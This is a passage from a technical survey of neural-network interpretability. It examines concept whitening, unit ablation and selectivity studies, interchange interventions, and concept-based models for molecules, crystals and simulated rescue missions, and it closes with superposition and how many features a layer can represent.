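The rotation can also preserve a difference that the ReLU would erase on the original axes. Without the rotation, whitened activations of (−1, −2) and (−2, −1) both become (0, 0) after the ReLU. With it, the first still becomes (0, 0), but the second becomes (0, 1).

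A linear layer after the ReLU can't repair this, because any weighted sum of the two rectified scores can bend only where one of the rotated scores crosses zero, and the old function bent where the first unit crossed zero. The convolution before the whitening layer could learn to cancel Q by rotating its own output, but the next alignment step would then start turning Q back towards the concepts.

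In a standard ResNet18, a ReLU directly follows the normalization layers that Chen and colleagues replaced, so the choice of axes affects the computation there. But the next convolution may still not use the "airplane" unit, because its weights on that unit can be zero.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* gives evidence that units are special directions in trained networks. The researchers rotated a layer's activations at random, set one coordinate to zero and rotated them back, which deletes a random direction instead of a unit. The rotations alone don't change the network's answers, so any damage comes from the deletion. Deleting a random direction did less damage to any single class than deleting a unit typically did. But ordinary training shaped those units, while concept whitening imposes its named axes from outside, so its axes may not matter as much.

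### The dispute over selective units

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a unit that responds strongly to one class is important to the network. Morcos and colleagues measured class selectivity with the index

(μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_other its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 elsewhere has a selectivity of 0.5. They then removed units one at a time and measured the overall loss.

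A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage removing it caused. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a network for the small pictures of CIFAR-10, mostly because of the early layers, and in a 50-layer ImageNet network selective units did not appear to matter more than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying networks through such units could mislead people. They added that they had measured selectivity only for the answer classes, so the result might not extend to features such as "airplane" in a scene classifier.

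*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* replied later in 2018 that overall accuracy hides the effect of removing a unit. Removing a bed detector from a scene classifier lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 365 classes, those two drops lower the overall figure by only 0.1 points. In the last convolutional layer, removing any one of more than half of the units lowered accuracy by over 10 points for some class, and removing more selective units tended to cause larger drops.

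In 2020, Bau and colleagues ran their ski-resort test on all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, close to chance. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered it by only 3.6 points. The units that mattered to many classes also matched human concepts best, which suggests that the network identifies many scenes from the same recognisable objects.

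These experiments show that trained networks use selective units, but a network might have performed equally well without developing them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding average selectivity to the training loss, with a weight that could reward or penalise it.

| ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.35 | 51.6% |
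| Moderate penalty | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| Stronger penalty | 0.12 | about the same as ordinary training |

Accuracy got worse only when selectivity fell below about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest weight tested, and accuracy fell to about 25% at a high weight.

Training could have lowered the penalty without removing selectivity by rotating the network's selective directions away from individual units, since a linear next layer could undo the rotation. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective linear combinations of units. The selectivity of those combinations also fell, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. So training had mostly removed the selectivity instead of moving it into combinations of units.

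I think the two sets of results are compatible. Removal tests measure whether a finished network relies on a unit, while Leavitt and Morcos tested whether a network has to develop such units at all. Removal tests matter more for someone interpreting an "airplane" unit. Leavitt and Morcos's results are a reason not to assume that training will make good use of a concept just because it has a clean unit. They don't imply that concept whitening harms accuracy, because Leavitt and Morcos pushed each hidden unit towards a single answer class, while concept whitening assigns only a few axes to concepts.

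### Swapping a unit's value between inputs

Removal and shuffling show that a unit matters. An interchange intervention tests whether the unit plays a particular role, by giving it the value it would have for a chosen second input and checking whether the network's answer changes as that role predicts. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) turned this intervention into a training method.

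The method needs a causal model, a simple description of the steps the network should follow. The network processes two inputs, the base and the source. The experimenter copies one unit's activation from the source run into the base run and lets the network finish. The same swap in the causal model gives the answer the network should produce. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's answer matches the causal model's.

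Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden units are

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1. It gets all four inputs right. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1, and at most 0.55 otherwise.

Suppose h₁ is meant to represent x₁ and h₂ to represent x₂. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping h₁ should give the network x₁ = 1 from the source and x₂ = 1 from the base, so it should answer "true". But h₁ is 0.45 and h₂ is 0.5, so their sum is only 0.95 and the network answers "false". This happens because each unit also carries a little information about the other input, and whether the sum reaches the threshold depends on that information. Of the 32 possible swaps, 26 give the correct answer, an interchange accuracy of 81.25%.

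Interchange intervention training adjusts the network's weights to make a swapped run give the causal model's answer. In this example, a single update raises interchange accuracy to 100% without changing any ordinary answer. In a deeper network, the gradient passes back through both the base run and the source run, so it also trains the layers that produce the swapped value, which the alignment step in concept whitening does not do.

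Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet18 that saw four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determined which of the other three the network should report. The researchers assigned one quarter of an early layer's feature maps to each digit. The test pictures contained digits in positions where they had never appeared during training.

| Training | Correct answers on test pictures | Correct answers after swaps |
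|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| With labels for the digit in each quarter | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| With extra pictures made by exchanging quarters | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange training and digit labels | 96.0% | 96.6% |

The second row most resembles concept whitening, because the labels encourage each part of the layer to represent its digit without specifying how later layers should use it. Those labels alone brought no improvement. But the standard network also failed every ordinary test question, so its low score after swaps is partly due to a general failure on new combinations. On the training pictures, both networks already had interchange accuracies of about 89%.

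A language experiment shows more clearly that a network can answer correctly without using its units as intended. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. After training on extra recombined sentences, BERT answered almost perfectly, but its interchange accuracy was very low. Interchange training raised both answer accuracy and interchange accuracy to about 100% when they assigned the intermediate step to the middle or later layers.

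### An interchange test for an "airplane" unit

Running this test exactly on a whitened network requires a task with a known rule, such as answering "yes" only if a picture shows both an airplane and a runway. One would copy the "airplane" feature map from a source picture into the network's processing of a base picture, then check whether the answer depends on whether the source shows an airplane and the base shows a runway. The playing-card pictures used to test bottleneck models would also work, because the three cards determine the poker hand.

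Ordinary photographs have no exact rule, but the direction of the change is still informative. Suppose later layers raise the "airfield" score when the "airplane" unit fires. The table gives the predicted effect of a swap if the unit detects airplanes and if it detects sky instead.

| Base picture | Source of the "airplane" map | Airfield score if the unit detects airplanes | Airfield score if it detects sky |
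|---|---|---|---|
| Empty runway under open sky | Airplane in a hangar | Rises | Falls |
| Airplane in the sky | Airplane in a hangar | Stays the same | Falls |
| Airplane in a hangar | Empty sky | Falls | Rises |
| Airplane in a hangar | Empty workshop | Falls | Stays the same |

These swaps distinguish two kinds of unit that shuffling could rate as equally important. They also test what happens when evidence is added, which shuffling hardly does for a single scene class.

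A swap may leave the answer unchanged even if later layers use the named unit, because those layers may also get information about the base picture's airplanes from the skip connection or the free units. Swaps can also create states that no input produces, such as h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5 together in the "x₁ and x₂" example. Choosing pictures that are similar apart from the airplane would reduce this problem.

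Comparing each swap with a change to the picture itself would help. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes the causal concept effect, which is the change in a network's output when a concept in its input changes. If adding an airplane to a runway photograph raised the "airfield" score but swapping in the unit's value did not, the network would be recognising airplanes by some means other than that unit. Software for the swaps already exists, such as *pyvene* (2024), a library for running and training PyTorch models with interventions. Researchers have also used interchange training beyond its first test cases. For example, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies it to a network that predicts blood glucose.

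Two studies of networks with whitened concept units run a similar test, but they overwrite units with chosen values instead of copying values from another input. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) let an expert correct the concept units of game-playing agents. They expect corrections to work less well when the agent has more residual units, the counterpart of free axes, because the expert can't correct errors in those units.

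*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) also sets concept units to wrong values. If the named concepts fully determine the answer, this should reduce accuracy to near chance, and any accuracy above that must come from the residual units. Setting the units to correct values is a weaker test, because it improved the answers even in models whose residual units contained concept information. The equivalent test for an "airplane" unit would be to switch it on in pictures without airplanes and off in pictures with them.

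### Causal tests of other labelled representations

*Concept Layers* (2025), which uses a different method, gives some evidence that a network uses a named concept. It turns down an "Economy" concept in a classifier of Yelp reviews and gives examples of negative reviews that the classifier then labels positive. These selected examples show that the concept can affect predictions, but not how often it does or whether other concepts stay unaffected.

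*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) includes that second requirement. Removing a concept such as layout should reduce a model to guessing layouts at chance but leave it able to identify shapes and strokes. The paper reports its results under the heading "Representations are *Not* Causal". By the same standard, removing an "airplane" unit should impair the recognition of airplanes but not of beds.

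*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) reports a more successful removal in a small network that reproduces colours. Training confined vivid hues to two of the network's four latent dimensions. When the researchers cut the connections to those two, the reproduced colours shifted towards grey, so the network was using those dimensions for hue and had no full substitute elsewhere. A scene classifier with 512 units and skip connections has many more places where a substitute could exist.

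Researchers also use interventions to check explanations and correct models. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) removes automatically discovered concept directions to test whether the highest-ranked ones separate two classes, such as beagles and English foxhounds. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) replaces predicted concepts with their true values and measures how much the predictions that depend on them improve. Its models connect concepts in a causal graph, so correcting one concept can also correct the concepts it affects.

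Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, make causal effects part of the training loss. They freeze a trained network and add a part that represents each concept by a vector, whose length indicates whether the concept is present. A final part computes the answer from these vectors alone, so there are no free units or bypasses. The main losses impose three conditions:

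- Replacing the vector of an absent concept with one that marks it as present should not change the answer.
- The separate effects of the concepts that are present should add up to the correct answer.
- The total effect of all the concepts should equal the sum of their separate effects.

An optional loss makes every concept that is present contribute at least an equal share of the effect, so that one concept can't produce all of it.

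The first condition is odd because it discourages the response that an interchange test is meant to detect. If an "airplane" vector raises the score for "airfield" in pictures with airplanes, then putting such a vector into a picture of an empty runway should raise that score too. When effects simply add up, the network can satisfy all three conditions only if the inserted vectors differ from real "airplane" vectors or its final part processes them differently.

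Rountree and colleagues also make claims only about how a concept's vector affects the output, not about how the concept in the input affects it. A vector named "airplane" could therefore have a large, well-measured causal effect even if it responded to sky.

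## Concept whitening on molecules, crystals and simulated agents

Software can count the nitrogen atoms in a molecule exactly, which makes the label of a "nitrogen" unit much easier to check than that of an "airplane" unit, where people have to judge what each photograph shows. A researcher can compare the unit's activation with the true count on every molecule, or add a nitrogen atom and see how the activation changes. Three groups have applied concept whitening to data with concepts that software can measure exactly: molecules, crystals, and people moving through a simulated building. They mostly report how well the networks did their main task, and they made little use of the exact quantities to test the units.

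### From image regions to atoms

A graph neural network takes a graph as input. For a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. Each layer computes a new list of activations for every atom from the atom's previous list and those of its neighbours, so after three layers an atom's activations depend on everything up to three bonds away. The network then merges the lists of all atoms into one, which it uses to classify the molecule.

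Proietti, Ragno and colleagues (2023) tried three graph neural networks in *Explainable AI in drug discovery*. A graph convolutional network (GCN) combines an atom's neighbours with fixed weights, a graph attention network (GAT) learns the weights, and a graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds the neighbours and passes the sum through another small network. Each had three layers of 128 units, and concept whitening replaced batch normalization in each layer. The whitening and rotation work as they do for pictures, with atoms in place of image regions.

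The concepts are molecular descriptors, which the chemistry software RDKit calculates. Since these are continuous quantities or counts, Proietti and colleagues set a threshold for each one and used the molecules on one side of it as the concept's examples. For predicting whether a compound crosses from the blood into the brain, they chose five:

| Concept | What it measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
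| QED | Overall similarity to oral drugs, from 0 to 1 | Above 0.6244 |
| TPSA | Polar surface area | Above 70.73 |
| LogP | Preference for an oily solvent over water | Below 5 |
| NOCount | Number of nitrogen and oxygen atoms | Below 5 |
| Heteroatoms | Number of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen | Below 6 |

The threshold for LogP comes from Lipinski's rule of five, a rule of thumb for oral drugs, and the other four thresholds are averages over the collection.

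The thresholds make the names misleading. Alignment raises the "NOCount" axis for molecules with *few* nitrogen and oxygen atoms, so a high value should mean a low count. A threshold that nearly every molecule meets also gives the alignment step little signal, because the mean of the examples lies close to the centre of the whitened data. If 95% of molecules have a LogP below 5, that distance is only 0.23, even if the layer measures the concept exactly. For a concept found in 5% of molecules, it would be 4.4.

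The alignment step also needs one score for each molecule. Proietti and colleagues tried the maximum over atoms, the mean, and the mean of the positive values. Max-pooling over small windows has no direct equivalent on a graph, so they added two rules based on top-k pooling, which keeps the share of atoms that score highest along a learned direction. One rule averages the remaining atoms' values, and the other weights those values by the atoms' scores along that direction.

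None of these rules can give a count. Suppose an axis scores 1 at every heteroatom and 0 elsewhere. The maximum is 1 whether the molecule has one heteroatom or ten, and the mean is 0.1 both for one heteroatom among 10 atoms and for five among 50. Adding up the scores would give the number of heteroatoms.

### Better predictions, but not necessarily because of the concepts

Proietti and colleagues tested the networks on four datasets from MoleculeNet, a standard set of chemistry benchmarks. The tasks are to predict whether a molecule enters the brain (BBBP), blocks an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease (BACE), failed drug trials because it was toxic (ClinTox), or stops HIV from replicating (HIV). The table shows the AUC for these tasks, not for the concepts, before and after adding concept whitening with max pooling. Each figure is an average over 15 runs.

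| Network | BBBP | BACE | ClinTox | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.88 → 0.91 | 0.86 → 0.92 | 0.86 → 0.93 | 0.79 → 0.79 |
| GAT | 0.89 → 0.97 | 0.86 → 0.93 | 0.84 → 0.88 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| GIN | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.87 → 0.91 | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.78 → 0.79 |

These gains are much larger than any Chen and colleagues saw on photographs. Proietti and colleagues credit the concepts, which they think make the atoms' activations more informative. But the networks with concept whitening also trained for up to 50 more epochs, because a single extra epoch gave very poor results. The original networks had already stopped improving, so more training may not explain much of the gain, but nobody tested them with the same extra training. Whitening could also help by itself, since Holstege and colleagues saw large gains from whitening in linear classifiers without concepts.

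Tests with one concept at a time suggest that the choice of concept hardly matters. On ClinTox, the AUC rose from 0.86 to between 0.91 and 0.95 with each of eight concepts. On Tox21, which covers 12 toxicity tests, it rose from 0.90 to between 0.96 and 0.98 with each of 14 concepts, including the number of chlorine atoms and the number of aromatic bonds. With five of those concepts together, it reached only 0.94. If the gains came from chemical knowledge, one would expect some concepts to help much more than others, and five to help more than one. The simplest explanation for the gains is something all the runs shared, such as whitening or the extra training.

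The rotation does affect accuracy, though. The pooling rule influences training only through the alignment step, yet the GAT's AUC on Tox21 ranged from 0.64 to 0.94 depending on the rule. The GIN did worse with concept whitening under every rule: its AUC fell from 0.94 to at most 0.85. Whitening alone can't explain these differences, which show that a bad rotation can do serious harm but not that a good one helps.

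Some of the largest gains come from replacing instance normalization with a form of batch normalization. With instance normalization, which normalizes each molecule separately, the original GAT had an AUC of only 0.60 on BBBP. Concept whitening raised it to 0.92, but plain batch normalization gave 0.89. La Rosa, one of Proietti's co-authors, explains in the thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) that the concept whitening layer recovers the performance because it is a variant of batch normalization.

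One could separate the causes by training a whitening layer with a fixed random rotation for the same number of epochs. Neither Proietti and colleagues nor La Rosa reports such a test.

Rivera, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GlassMol*, ran a related control on concept bottleneck models for molecules. Their models learn to predict exact RDKit values instead of which side of a threshold a molecule is on. GPT-4 picks 40 relevant descriptors from a pool of 200. These clearly outperformed 40 random ones, so the choice of concepts did matter there. But adding random noise to the concept values barely changed performance, so good predictions don't show that the units measure their descriptors precisely.

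Rivera and colleagues also used a harder test, splitting the molecules by scaffold, or core structure, so that the test molecules were unlike those seen in training. Their graph network's AUC for predicting entry into the brain rose from 0.840 to 0.867 with the bottleneck. Proietti and colleagues don't describe how they split their data, so their 0.97 may not be comparable.

### Whether the molecular units match chemistry

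Proietti and colleagues measured each concept's importance by adding up the positive directional derivatives along its axis, whereas Chen and colleagues used a shuffling test. In the first layer of the BBBP network, the five concepts had similar importance. In the third layer, QED mattered most, followed by the number of heteroatoms and NOCount, while TPSA and LogP seemed almost irrelevant.

They see this as agreement with Sakiyama, Fukuda and Okuno (2021), in *Prediction of Blood-Brain Barrier Penetration (BBBP) Based on Molecular Descriptors*. The three important concepts are the only ones of the five that appeared in all of that study's best-performing descriptor sets. But other chemists rank the descriptors differently, so almost any ranking would agree with some study. The software used in *4-Aminoquinoline-Based Adamantanes as Potential Anticholinesterase Agents in Symptomatic Treatment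 of Alzheimer’s Disease* predicts entry into the brain from polar surface area and LogP, the two concepts that the network seemed not to use. *A Generally Applicable Computer Algorithm Based on the Group Additivity Method* finds practically no correlation between either of them and the measured ratio of a compound's concentrations in brain and blood.

The ranking is also hard to interpret because the concepts overlap. QED is calculated from eight properties, including LogP and polar surface area, so the network could use both through the QED axis. Polar surface area comes mainly from nitrogen and oxygen atoms, which NOCount counts. The sum also leaves out negative values, so if the derivatives are of the score for "enters the brain", a concept that lowers the score would seem unimportant even if the network relied on it heavily. TPSA may be such a concept, because a large polar surface generally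 makes it harder for a molecule to enter the brain.

The similarity measurements have a related problem. La Rosa reports that the normalized similarity between examples of NOCount and TPSA fell from 0.37 to 0.2 with concept whitening, and describes the two as dissimilar properties. They are dissimilar mostly because of the thresholds, which select molecules with few nitrogen and oxygen atoms for NOCount and molecules with a large polar surface for TPSA. Few molecules have both. The similarity between TPSA and LogP was 0.68, which La Rosa takes as a sign that the layer preserves a real chemical relationship. But one molecule can be an example of both concepts, and shared examples raise the similarity in any network.

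The best evidence of grounding comes from GNNExplainer, a method that searches for the part of a graph that most affects an output. Proietti and colleagues applied it to the "heteroatoms" axis, and in the molecules they show, it mostly picked out oxygen and nitrogen atoms. Both are heteroatoms, so the axis seems to depend on the right parts of the molecule. But alignment should have made the axis respond to molecules with few heteroatoms, and the highlighting doesn't show whether these atoms raise or lower the score.

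They also removed the parts of each molecule that GNNExplainer marked as important for the prediction and measured how far the predicted probability fell. On BBBP, the average fall was 0.31 with concept whitening and 0.24 without it, but the standard deviations were about 0.4. On BACE, it was 0.45 for both networks. This experiment tests explanations of the final prediction, not the named units.

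Neither publication reports an AUC or a correlation for any named axis, although purity would have been the easiest property to test because RDKit gives the true value for every molecule. They don't test containment either. The derivatives are some evidence of use, but they can't show whether a unit plays the role its name suggests.

### Stacking and magnetism in delafossites

Delafossites are layered crystals with the formula ABC₂, where A and B are metals and C is oxygen, sulphur, selenium or tellurium. Joseph, Kiem and colleagues (*Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds*, 2025) calculated the stable geometry of 33,520 of them and trained graph networks to recognise three ways the layers can stack. The concepts were the three angles in a triangle of A, B and C atoms, which software computes from the atoms' positions. They included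 the concept loss in the total training loss, so it could also train the earlier layers, unlike in the original method.

The network with concept whitening classified 84.94% of the crystals correctly, compared with 85.58% for the one with batch normalization. Both learned from the angles as well as the stacking types, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one for molecules. But Joseph and colleagues replaced batch normalization with both whitening and rotation, so either could cause a difference between the networks.

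They argue that the main benefit is robustness. When they reduced the weight of the concept loss to 0.0001, accuracy with batch normalization dropped to about 68%, more than 15 points below concept whitening. With extreme noise in the concept values, accuracy was about 68% with batch normalization and 72% with concept whitening. Wrong stacking labels in the training data affected both networks about equally.

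The experiment with smaller datasets suggests that chance strongly affects such comparisons. The batch normalization network scored about 82% with 1% of the data but only 79% with 50%. More data should not make a network worse, so results probably vary by several points from run to run. The 1% dataset also has only about 50 test crystals, so concept whitening's two-point lead there is a difference of one crystal.

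For magnetism, Joseph and colleagues used nine concepts, including the numbers of electrons in the metals' d shells and exchange couplings, which describe how strongly the magnetic moments of nearby atoms influence each other. The network classified crystals as non-magnetic, ferromagnetic (with moments lined up) or antiferromagnetic (with neighbouring moments opposed) with 82.6% accuracy. However, 73% to 91% of the crystals are non-magnetic, depending on the stacking, so a model that always answered "non-magnetic" would be right that often. Joseph and colleagues did not compare concept whitening with batch normalization on this task, so it is unknown whether concept whitening helped.

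This study did compare its units with exact quantities. It reports an R² (the share of a quantity's variance that a unit explains) of about 0.6 for the d-electron counts and 0.4 to 0.5 for the best-represented couplings. But Joseph and colleagues define the measure by how strongly "any latent dimension" correlates with the concept, so the best match could be a unit not tied to any concept. In that case, R² would not measure the purity of the assigned unit.

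The values are hard to interpret too. The network receives each atom's number of d electrons as an input, so even the best unit, at 0.6, lost much of that information. The couplings are not inputs, but they are closely tied to the answer, because positive values favour ferromagnetic order and negative ones antiferromagnetic order. A network trained only to classify magnetism would probably develop units that correlate with them.

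Joseph and colleagues also call R² "concept importance", although it measures what a unit represents, not whether later layers use it. For grounding, they map which atoms and bonds matter for two coupling concepts in one crystal, FeCuO₂, and concede that the simpler electron concepts didn't map properly onto the atoms. They did not test containment or use.

### Predicting where people intend to go

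Oguntola and colleagues wanted a model with a "theory of mind", one that infers what someone else believes and wants. They used recordings of 75 rescue missions that people had played in Minecraft, in which each player had ten minutes to find and treat victims in a damaged building. Fixed rules turn what the player has seen into a map of probable beliefs about the building. A neural network then predicts the player's intention, which is the next room or victim the player will head for. Concept whitening replaces batch normalization at the network's narrowest point.

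Three of the ten concepts describe what is in view (a door or opening, a critical victim, or a less urgent victim), four divide the mission into time intervals, and three record what the researchers had told the player about the victims' value and the meaning of a warning beep. Only the last three are about the player's knowledge. All ten labels come from the game recordings and the experiment's design, so nobody had to guess what a player was thinking.

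The table shows how often the network predicted the intention correctly. Its starting weights were either random or taken from the network without concept whitening.

| Concepts | Random start | Trained start |
|---|---|---|
| No concept whitening | 73.0% | – |
| View only (3) | 41.2% | 54.9% |
| View and time (7) | 69.2% | 77.9% |
| View, time and knowledge (10) | 84.0% | 84.1% |

Whitening alone can't explain this pattern, because all six networks with concept whitening use whitening, yet three do worse than the network without it and three do better. The pattern is therefore the strongest evidence in the three studies that the choice of concepts affects accuracy. But it is hard to see why leaving out the time and knowledge concepts should lower accuracy to more than 30 points below that of the ordinary network, since the input still contains the same information and the free axes could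 still represent those concepts. The test set had only 15 missions, and Oguntola and colleagues give no spread between runs, so unstable training may be part of the reason. Repeating the test with ten arbitrary sets of moments as concepts would show whether the concepts' meaning matters.

The concepts are also correlated with one another, so uncorrelated axes fit them badly. Every player belongs to exactly one of the three knowledge conditions, so any two of them determine the third. If the conditions are equally common, the average correlation between each condition and its axis can be at most 0.82. The four time intervals have the same problem.

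Oguntola and colleagues estimate a concept's importance from its average activation, which doesn't show whether the network uses the concept. When the network predicted that a player was heading for a critical victim, the "critical victim in view" axis was strongly active and the axes for times after five minutes were inactive. This fits the rules of the game, in which critical victims die after five minutes, and is a useful check on whether the axes match their names. However, the study reports no purity score for any axis.

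Using only the ten activations, a simple decision tree identified with 93.0% accuracy whether the network had predicted a critical victim, another victim or an opening. The activations therefore carry a lot of information about the network's prediction. But victims and openings in view are also obvious clues to where someone will go, so the tree might do well even if the later layers didn't use the named units. Connections from the earlier layers also bypass the concept whitening layer, so it can't guarantee that the information the later layers use is confined to the named units.

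*Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) models the beliefs of simulated agents and drops concept whitening for this purpose. It lets the units for related beliefs correlate with one another and instead tries to make the belief units as a group statistically independent of the residual units. This addresses containment more directly than whitening does, but it only keeps information about beliefs out of the residual units and doesn't confine each belief to its own unit.

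## Whether every unit can have one concept of its own

Most units in a concept whitening layer are not assigned a concept. Published image experiments have used between 3 and about 40 labelled axes, in layers that usually have hundreds. The alignment objective leaves the other, free axes undetermined. In a layer of 512 units with three labelled axes, 129,286 of the 130,816 angles that define a rotation have no effect on the objective. With 38 labelled axes, 112,101 still have no effect. The classification loss may shape the free axes, but nothing in the method makes a free axis represent a single thing, and it may respond to a mixture of ten concepts.

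An obvious remedy is to name every axis, and Chen and colleagues write that one might wish for each point in the latent space to have "an interpretation in terms of known concepts". This would require four things to be true:

- What the layer represents divides into separate concepts that people could name.
- There are no more of these concepts than units.
- Each concept needs only one dimension.
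- People can supply labelled examples of all of them.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, rank similar properties from weakest to strictest. They expect most networks to represent separate features, each with its own direction, but only some to have no more features than dimensions or to line features up with units. They define a feature roughly as a property that a large enough network would reliably give its own unit, whether or not people have a word for it. A network that predicts how proteins fold, for instance, might use a chemical structure that no chemist has described. A layer can therefore divide neatly into features that nobody can name.

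### More features than dimensions

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

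Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart (cosine 0.31), and the others are 144° apart (cosine −0.81). If only one feature is present, with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and applying a ReLU leaves only the present feature's reading above zero. But if two features that aren't neighbours are both present with strength 1, their readings are only 0.19, while the reading for the absent feature between them is 0.62, so the arrangement works only if features rarely occur together.

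Larger layers have room for far more directions. A 512-dimensional layer can have at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can have many more if small overlaps are allowed. The cosine between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044, and has about a 4 in a trillion chance of falling outside ±0.3. Since 100,000 random directions form 5 billion pairs, the expected number of pairs outside that range is 0.02, and the chance of having none is about 98%.

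Far more than 100,000 directions can exist without any two overlapping too much. If someone drew 250 billion random directions and deleted one from every pair that overlapped too much, about 125 billion would remain.

In practice, the limit is on how many features can be present at once. Suppose a layer stores 100,000 features along random directions, and a later layer counts a feature as present when the activation along its direction exceeds 0.5. With 5 features present, the expected number of false alarms is about 0.02. With 10 it is about 17, and with 20 about 570.

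These figures assume that features occur independently. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most research on superposition has also assumed sparse, uncorrelated features. Overlap between correlated concepts can be useful. If nearly every image of an airplane also shows sky, an airplane direction that overlaps with the sky direction raises the reading for sky mostly when sky is present. Elhage and colleagues also say it is very unclear how much of what they found in toy networks applies to real ones.

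### What a named axis looks like under superposition

A named axis can score very well on purity in such a layer. Suppose every picture contains exactly 10 of the 100,000 features, and the "airplane" axis points along the airplane feature. Airplane pictures then score about seven standard deviations higher than other pictures, so the AUC is practically 1. But only about 0.5% of the variance on the axis comes from airplanes, and the rest is interference from the other features. Because only 1 picture in 10,000 shows an airplane, only about 37% of the pictures that score above a threshold halfway between the two averages are airplane pictures.

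Concept whitening can't remove this interference, because whitening and rotation together form an invertible linear map. The map turns 100,000 directions in 512 dimensions into 100,000 other directions, and there are still 512 dimensions.

Accuracy barely falls when a few axes are named, because the map discards nothing. With three named axes, the other 509 can hold as many overlapping features as before, and the named axes can carry some of them too. A layer with only one concept per unit could hold only 512 features and would have to drop the rest, just as the toy network dropped three of its five. Tests with a few named axes can't show how far accuracy would then fall, because that depends on how much the task relies on the dropped features.

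Some concepts also need more than one axis. An airplane's compass direction is an example, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but lie at opposite ends of a scale from 0° to 360°. Two units, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine, can represent the direction without a jump, but neither unit represents it alone. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds that a network may represent features nonlinearly, or have compositional representations that don't consist of features at all. A unit can then mix concepts even if the layer has spare dimensions.

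### Naming 256 concepts in 256 dimensions

*ConceptBasis* comes much closer to the ideal than any concept whitening experiment. It puts small trainable networks on top of a frozen model that matches pictures with captions, and gives each of 256 concepts its own direction in a 256-dimensional space. To choose the concepts, a language model suggested tags for pictures of everyday objects, and the method merged tags with nearly the same meaning and kept the 256 most common groups. The language model then labelled every picture for each of these concepts.

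After training, the typical overlap between two concept directions (the root mean square of their cosines) was 0.057. The overlap was 0.171 when the added networks learned only to match pictures with captions and each direction came from the average of a concept's pictures. Random directions in 256 dimensions would have an overlap of 0.0625. The method therefore reduced the overlap from nearly three times the chance level to slightly below it.

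The directions also combined better. In one test, *ConceptBasis* added up each picture's scores for ten attributes and used the totals to find which of 278 pictures the attributes described. The right picture was among the top five 72.8% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the averages. Matching pictures with full captions worked as well as before.

However, individual concepts became harder to detect. Over 174 concepts, the average AUC was 0.868, compared with 0.907 for directions based on averages, which can use correlated cues such as sky for airplanes. The number of concepts equals the number of dimensions only because the researchers stopped at 256 concepts. Rarer concepts have no direction of their own, and nothing in the training keeps them from overlapping with the named ones.

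### Axes that people can read without labels

Some axes may not need labels. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning*, analyse models such as CLIP, which has separate encoders for pictures and text and scores a picture against a caption by the inner product of their vectors. Rotating both sets of vectors in the same way leaves every score unchanged, so the individual coordinates of an ordinary CLIP model have no particular meaning.

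Zhao and Li write the score of picture u and text v as

σ₁a₁(u)b₁(v) + σ₂a₂(u)b₂(v) + …,

where the functions a₁, a₂, … are uncorrelated and equally scaled, as are b₁, b₂, and so on. The strengths σ₁, σ₂, … form the model's spectrum, from strongest to weakest. They then require the text coordinates to be white, and the picture coordinates to be uncorrelated and sorted by variance. If all the strengths differ, only one set of axes meets these conditions, apart from a choice of sign.

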